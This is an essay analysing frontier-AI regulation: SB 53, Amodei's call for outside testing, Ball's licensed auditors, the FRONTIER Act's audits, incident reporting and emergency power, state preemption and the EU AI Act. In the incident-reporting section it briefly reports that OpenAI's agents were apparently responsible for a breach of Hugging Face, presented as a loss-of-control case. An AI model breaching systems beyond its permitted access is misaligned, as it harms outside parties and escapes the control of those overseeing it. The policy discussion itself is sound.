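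Restaurants offer a more direct test. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring them to display hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and fewer people were hospitalized with food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the effect on illness, attributing the apparent drop to a salmonella outbreak that had made the previous years unusually bad. Even if the original finding is right, the county had advantages that California lacks with AI. County inspectors determined the grades, and diners could easily understand them and eat elsewhere. Under SB 53, each developer assesses itself, and the people most at risk may not be its customers.

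The legislators who wrote the state laws have asked for more. In September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois urged the leading developers to negotiate a joint limit on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they wanted the pact because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and that they didn't see it as a replacement for legislation.

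## Audits, a federal standard and the power to stop a model

Many people who supported disclosure laws in 2025 expected the reports to guide a stricter law later. By June 2026, Dario Amodei thought it was time for that stricter law.

### Amodei's case for going further

Amodei gave his reasons in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with a legislative proposal from Anthropic. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company already thought AI might one day help somebody make biological weapons or cause serious harm on its own, but it didn't know exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had the same problem with its own voluntary policy. He says staff working from a fixed list of safety requirements can end up spending 95% of their effort on items that matter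 very little. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies, so in 2025 he backed transparency, which would produce evidence for a better-aimed law.

Amodei changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage a frontier model could do to banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and risks from AI systems acting outside human control not long after.

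He now wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified outsider would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private body authorised by the government. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse a release, but only on those four grounds and with protection against political favouritism. Developers would also have to meet security standards for their model weights and report incidents promptly.

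Amodei's argument that lawmakers should wait until a risk is definite supports acting on cyberattacks, which now meet that test, better than acting on the biological danger, which is still a forecast. He could reply that waiting for proof would be reckless because a software company can repair a flaw but nobody can recall a pathogen. That is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it conflicts with his plan to wait for evidence. The evidence that persuaded him also came from his own company's model, not from reports that developers filed under SB 53.

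In the same essay, Amodei complains that American and European regulators typically take seven to eight years to approve a drug, partly because they assume that most drugs don't work, and he wants them to move faster. A libertarian may ask why an AI regulator wouldn't become just as slow. Amodei answers that AI itself brings new dangers that emerge quickly, while in medicine he worries more about regulators holding up progress. This explains why he wants more regulation of AI and less of medicine, but not how an AI regulator would stay fast.

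Tests can also pass dangerous models and fail safe ones. Suppose developers plan to release 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. On average it would block 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about 70% of the blocked models would be safe. If each wrongful block costs $500 million, the test is worth its cost only if a dangerous model would do at least $1.2 billion of harm. If only one model in 200 is dangerous, the harm would have to be at least about $12 billion. A power to block releases is therefore easier to justify for catastrophic risks than for ordinary defects. A quick appeal strengthens the case for it by reducing the cost of wrongful blocks.

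Some proposals would go beyond blocking models. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) says the department could then nationalise the technology if it thought certain disasters likely enough. The article objects that fewer people will want to advance the frontier if the government can take any company whose product is too good. Amodei's plan doesn't include that power, but investors would still have to allow for the chance that officials would block a finished model under it.

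### Ball's licensed private auditors

Dean Ball also wants outsiders to check frontier developers, but he opposes giving the job to one central regulator. The plan that Ball published in 2025 works like this:

1. A legislature authorises a government body to license private organisations that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each organisation publishes its own safety and security standards.
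3. A developer can choose to join one of them, which audits the developer regularly and certifies that it meets the standards.
4. In return, the developer gains protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over its customers' misuse of its models. It loses the protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully, or stops complying.
5. The government reviews the private organisations and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

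A developer could stay out of the scheme and risk lawsuits under existing law, so developers will join only if they think the protection outweighs the burden of meeting the standards. Those that join would still face claims under civil rights and consumer protection law.

Ball doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt fast enough. He estimates that AI algorithms become around 400% more efficient each year, while computing power also gets cheaper, so he expects an ability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within about a year. A single agency would also commit the whole industry to one untried approach. Several private bodies could try different tests and standards, and the government could see which worked. These bodies could also pass safety information between competing developers, who risk antitrust trouble if they share it directly.

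Auditors may compete by being lenient. Suppose a strict auditor's standards cost a developer $50 million a year and a lenient auditor's cost $5 million, and both certificates give the same legal protection, worth $1 billion. Every developer would choose the lenient auditor unless it expected that auditor to lose its licence. If the developer would then lose its protection too, the strict auditor would be the better choice once the lenient one's yearly chance of losing its licence exceeded 4.5%, or 22.5% if the protection were worth only $200 million. The plan therefore depends on a government that can recognise a bad auditor, which takes some of the technical expertise Ball doubts it has.

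The reward also weakens liability. If a criminal misuses a certified model, the victims can't recover their losses from the developer unless an exception applies. This would change little after a $5 trillion disaster, since no developer could pay for it anyway. But a large developer could pay for a $10 billion disaster in full, so the scheme would give up liability where it works best. A cap on damages, or protection only for losses above what the developer can insure, would preserve more of the incentive to be careful.

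### What California and Illinois enacted

California and Illinois have passed different kinds of auditing law. California's SB 813 is based on the same idea as Ball's plan. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification would have been optional. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct.

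Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. It resembles California's SB 53 but includes the outside check that California's legislators removed. The 2028 start gives developers time to prepare and auditors time to gain expertise, which matters because few organisations have ever audited a frontier developer. The two states' approaches complement each other, since Illinois creates demand for auditors and California's register could help developers and the public identify them.

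### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It divides developers into three tiers, and companies in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
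| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments, with a report at least every six months |

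A company has to meet both financial tests, so a laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing stays in the lowest tier. The Commerce Department can raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let a smaller developer build a dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could bring that developer under the law.

The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Without them, the audit would be a weak test, because a developer could write whatever it liked. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

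Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year. If it has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, its expected harm is $10 billion a year and it passes. If the chance is 6%, the expected harm is $60 billion and it fails. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about which estimate is right. Critics of regulation should still like the definition, because it counts the benefits they accuse regulators of ignoring. People at risk may object that it lets benefits to customers justify risks to people who don't use the model.

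If the verifier finds the precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe its response and 30 days to publish a redacted report. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, though Commerce's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. A verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. That should discourage leniency, but the developer picks and pays the verifier, so a verifier that wants to keep a valuable client also has a reason to be lenient.

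Unlike Ball's plan, the bill protects the verifier rather than the developer from most lawsuits, so victims of a disaster could still sue the developer.

The bill's incident reporting rules are much stronger than California's. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the breach of Hugging Face would probably count. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so it would have had to tell Commerce by 23 July. Reports would remain confidential, though state attorneys general could sign up to receive them. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

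### The emergency power

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four stages:

1. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this in an emergency by explaining why in writing.
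2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must share the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.
4. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. This lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

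Congress would be notified of every order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders. Anthropic had none of these protections when the government forced Fable 5 off the market in June.

However, no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could wait up to 37 days before the order became final or lapsed. During that time, the developer would have to persuade the Secretary who had issued the order. The Fable order lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown could begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence.

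The word "imminent" also limits the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster that meets SB 53's casualty or damage threshold. A present risk of a distant disaster may therefore qualify. An official could argue that any model able to help with a biological weapon poses such a risk from the day its developer finishes training it.

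The clause most useful to libertarians makes this procedure the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, even for the President. A developer could sue over any order that bypassed it. But an official could try to avoid the clause by citing a different reason for the order. Commerce based the Fable order on a rule about foreign military intelligence, so to use the clause, Anthropic would have had to show that the government was really acting on fear of a catastrophe. Congress could close this gap by extending the clause to all safety and security orders against a model, and could let a judge suspend a provisional order within days.

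### The bargain over state laws

H.R. 9925 grew out of a much larger proposal. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its 269 pages also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its most disputed provision, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would block state laws for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption.

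The sponsors then introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reports that this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft.

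The July bill is narrower than the June draft, but its preemption would last longer because it has no expiry date. People still confuse the two. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, attacked a three-year limit he attributed to the frontier bill, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit was in the draft. His argument applies with more force to the bill, because states would have to wait for Congress to act, however long that took.

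The bill could also leave some developers with no frontier rules. It imposes federal duties only on frontier developers but restricts what states can require of any AI developer. If a company below the federal threshold built a dangerous model, a state couldn't make it publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The gap would widen each time Commerce raised the threshold. Limiting preemption to companies that have an equivalent federal duty would fix this without bringing back a patchwork of state rules for the largest developers.

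On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary calling for a floor instead of a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, and weaker ones would give way. Take the deadline for reporting incidents, which the July bill sets at 72 hours:

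| State rule | Under a ceiling | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Report within 24 hours | Federal 72 hours applies | State 24 hours applies |
| Report within 15 days | Federal 72 hours applies | Federal 72 hours applies |
| No rule | Federal 72 hours applies | Federal 72 hours applies |

Other comparisons are harder. A state might require reports within 24 hours, but only when somebody has been injured. That law would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents, so Congress would have to say who decides whether it is more protective.

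The change upsets the bargain behind the bill. Technology companies were to accept audits and an emergency power in return for one rulebook. If the federal law is only a floor, they would take on the federal duties and might still face stricter rules in any of the 50 states. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said at the December debate that the aim was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses most.

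States want to keep responding to problems while Congress moves slowly. Yet Fiefia told the same audience that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill divides responsibility in a similar way. Arnold and Amdur (2026) go further in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, arguing that Congress, not the states, should control a technology so important to national security and foreign relations. Much of the opposition to preemption therefore concerns other kinds of AI law or reflects a fear that a federal law would go out of date.

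Safety and privacy groups mostly ask whether the federal law would be strong enough to replace the state protections it displaced. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said at the debate that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A federal law that strong could then serve as the common standard, with courts settling direct conflicts. Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases.

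Libertarians who oppose most AI rules often want a federal standard. Neil Chilson (2026) of the Abundance Institute says in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* that the debate will decide whether America has "one AI market or fifty". He also fears that new state laws would shift enforcement from the people who misuse AI to the developers, who have more money. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute says in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it is a unifying statute that preempts state law.

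There is a principled reason for this. Libertarians usually favor competition between states, because a company can leave a state with bad laws. But a developer that moves to Texas must still follow California's law if it has customers in California. Developers tend to build one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for people in other states, who can't vote for its legislature.

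The cost argument is stronger for smaller companies. Suppose one disclosure law costs a developer $5 million a year and each additional state's version adds $1 million. Fifty versions would cost $54 million a year, which is 9% of revenue for a company with $600 million and 0.08% for one with $65 billion. The leading developers can afford that, but a challenger might struggle. So far only a few states have frontier laws, and New York's largely copies California's, so the present cost is much lower.

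Libertarians should also worry that a federal ceiling would put more power in the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable order, and give every lobby a single regulator to capture. Different state laws limit the damage from a bad rule and let legislators compare results.

### Europe's powers over frontier models

American developers with European customers already face a regulator that can stop a model. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such risk. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

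The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model without showing that a catastrophe is imminent. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.95 billion, compared with at most $365 million for a year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act's audit rules.

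Even Europe doesn't require licensing, so developers can release a model without the European Commission's approval. Europe's rules reduce the extra cost of an American law, because a developer that has assessed a model's risks to comply with them can reuse much of the work in the United States. The European rules don't help Americans if the developer keeps a model out of Europe. The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, so it's too early to tell whether it will use them cautiously or aggressively.

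### The outlook in December 2026

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. Like the liability bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), even a co-sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill "only the first step," a remark that critics can cite if they expect a modest law to grow.

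The new Democratic majorities will have many alternatives. Senator Maria Cantwell has her own framework. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department block model releases, the MONITOR Act would license them, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. These proposals compete for votes and time, and a member who thinks superintelligence should be illegal may see little value in a law that tells companies how to audit it.

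President Trump prefers the industry to police itself. His administration has opposed even a state disclosure bill, Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah, which used California's thresholds and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to bring it back.

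In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override many state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 had already told the attorney general to challenge such laws in court, but EPIC argues that no president can override them without Congress. If EPIC is right, Trump needs legislation, which gives Democrats bargaining power.

Londoño sees a chance for a light federal law in the split between Congress and the president. Members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but any bill has to survive a veto, so he hopes for one that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. A law that combined disclosure, audits and full preemption might do that. But Democrats would have less reason to accept it because it would override stronger state rules, and Trump would have little reason to sign a version that only set a minimum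 standard and let states go further.

One possible compromise would bar state rules only for the developers and subjects that the federal law covers, and let the bar expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Companies would have one set of rules for at least three years, and states would regain their powers if Congress failed to keep the law up to date. Without a deal, the first yearly audits that American law requires of frontier developers will take place in Illinois in 2028.
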